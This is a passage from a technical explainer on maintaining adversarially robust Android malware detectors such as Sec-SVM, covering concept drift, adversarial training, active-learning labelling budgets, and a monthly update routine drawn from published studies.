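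SVM-CB is also a poor substitute for Sec-SVM against evasion. After 25 feature changes, it detected 4.2% of the malware, compared with Sec-SVM's 15.0%. An attacker can use any feature whose weight has no limit.

McFadden and colleagues' three-year results cover a longer period. They average detectors trained on apps from 2021 and from 2022:

| Adversarial training | Ordinary SVM, AUT | Sec-SVM, AUT |
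|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 24.7% |
| On the greedy attack | 25.7% | 28.9% |
| On the learned attack, REPLICANT | 25.0% | 32.2% |

Capping the weights did not by itself slow the decline in F1. For both detectors without adversarial training, AUT was just under a third of the first-month F1. Sec-SVM retrained on REPLICANT had the highest AUT despite having the lowest first-month F1.

McFadden and colleagues suggest that the modified malware helped most types of detector generalise to later apps, but that doesn't explain why the ordinary SVM gained nothing. Another possibility is that the retrained Sec-SVM flagged more apps. Adversarial training adds malware to the training set, and Pendlebury and colleagues found that a larger share of malware in training can raise AUT. When they raised that share from 10% to 25% for Drebin's SVM, missed malware fell from 3,851 apps to 2,815, false alarms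 rose from 965 to 2,156, and AUT rose from 58% to 62%. It isn't possible to tell from F1 alone whether Sec-SVM changed in the same way.

In any case, an average F1 of 32.2% is too low for a detector in service. Someone has to update it.

### How many new apps to label

Updating the detector requires new apps with reliable labels, which take a lot of work to produce. *DRMD* cites estimates that up to 10,000 apps a day reach the Google Play store and that an average company can review about 80 a day by hand, less than 1% of that maximum.

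Operators can save work through active learning, in which the detector's own scores determine which apps people label. The usual choice is the apps with scores closest to the threshold, where the detector is least certain. Pendlebury and colleagues tested this with monthly updates to Drebin's SVM:

| New apps labelled over two years | AUT |
|---|---|
| None | 57.7% |
| 709 (1%) | 70.8% |
| 3,589 (5%) | 78.2% |
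| 7,189 (10%) | 79.6% |
| 71,988 (all) | 81.8% |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave more than half the benefit of labelling them all. Setting uncertain apps aside instead of classifying them raised AUT to 71.7% without new labels, but left 10,283 apps for someone to inspect.

If the operator labels only apps with uncertain scores, attackers can keep malware from being labeled by modifying it until its score is well inside the benign range. Labeling a small random sample as well gives the operator some chance of finding this malware and allows a fair estimate of how much malware the detector misses.

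### Why updates can undo robustness

Drift can make malware easier to hide even while the detector still catches it. In the earlier example with a lower limit of −0.1, hiding an app took at least 16 additions, but six may be enough for a newer variant that scores only 0.5. In Angioni and colleagues' test, the ordinary SVM's average score for malware fell below zero after ten months.

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) offers a similar explanation for its results on seven other types of detector, using apps from 2008 to 2020. Accuracy under attack fell more as the gap between training and testing grew, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.76. Retraining on all earlier years helped detectors based on permissions and intents, but not those based on counts of system calls. The attacks changed only feature vectors, and none of the detectors was a linear SVM, so the results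 are indirect evidence about Sec-SVM.

Updating restores accuracy on new apps, but it can reverse what adversarial training achieved. McFadden and colleagues updated detectors every month with 400 newly labelled apps, chosen by uncertainty. They then tested them against attackers who had learned their strategy in the training period and didn't change it afterwards. The figures are averages over seven types of detector:

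| Training and updates | AUT | Attack success, perfect knowledge | Attack success, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no updates | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary training, ordinary updates | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training, no updates | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, ordinary updates | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Adversarial training, updates with modified malware | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

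This is probably because ordinary updates contain benign apps but no malware modified to resemble them. If adversarial training has brought a benign feature's weight close to zero, new benign apps with that feature can make the weight negative again, so that adding the feature again helps an attacker. A cap limits how negative the weight can become, but these averages don't show how much the cap helped Sec-SVM.

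For the last row, McFadden and colleagues attacked each month's new malware and added the successful versions to the update. This kept the balance and lowered AUT by less than one point compared with ordinary updates alone.

The 0.6% is probably too low for an attacker who keeps learning. The researchers trained a new attacker against the adversarially trained detectors before any updates, and it succeeded 9.9% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for the attacker that didn't change. New code blocks would raise the rate further.

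Even an update meant to improve robustness can let some old attacks through. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) shows that an updated model can misclassify modified inputs that the previous model classified correctly. Suppose the old detector catches 900 of 1,000 modified apps and the new one catches 920. The new detector may catch 60 apps that the old one missed but miss 40 that it caught, and an attacker who kept those 40 can use them immediately. The overall detection rate doesn't show these losses, so the operator should keep the modified apps from earlier tests and check each one against the new detector.

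### A maintenance routine

Monthly updates are a reasonable starting point, since both Pendlebury and colleagues and McFadden and colleagues tested them. For each update, the operator can:

1. Label the most uncertain new apps and a random sample, and keep part of the random sample for testing.
2. Modify the new malware with a strong attack, using code from recent benign apps, and add the versions that escape to the training set.
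3. Retrain with the current weight limits, and train a second detector without limits on the same data for comparison.
4. Set both thresholds again on recent benign apps, at the false positive rate the detector will have in use.
5. Measure detection of the newest malware, the number of feature changes needed to hide it, and the success of both the old attack and a newly trained one.
6. Test the saved modified apps, and put the update into service only if the losses are acceptable.

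A month's random sample may contain too little malware to estimate the detection rate reliably, so the operator may need to combine several months. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the 2018 paper, warns that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time, so one good month is weak evidence that the routine is working.

The studies above kept their weight limits fixed, so they don't show when to change them. The way the cap works suggests these signs:

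| Result after an update | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors catch less new malware | Drift | Label more new apps and keep the limits |
| The detector without limits catches much more than the capped one, and the gap is growing | The cap has become too tight | Loosen the limits, starting with the upper one |
| Few weights are at their limits | The cap has little effect | Tighten the limits |
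| Detection is steady, but hiding malware takes fewer added features | Malware scores have fallen relative to the lower limit | Try a tighter lower limit |
| Only attacks with new code blocks succeed more often | Adversarial training did not cover those blocks | Add them to the training attack before changing the limits |

A growing training set can also drive more weights to their limits, because if C stays the same, the total loss grows relative to the weight penalty. If the set doubles in size, halving C keeps the balance between the two about the same. The operator should try this before loosening the limits.
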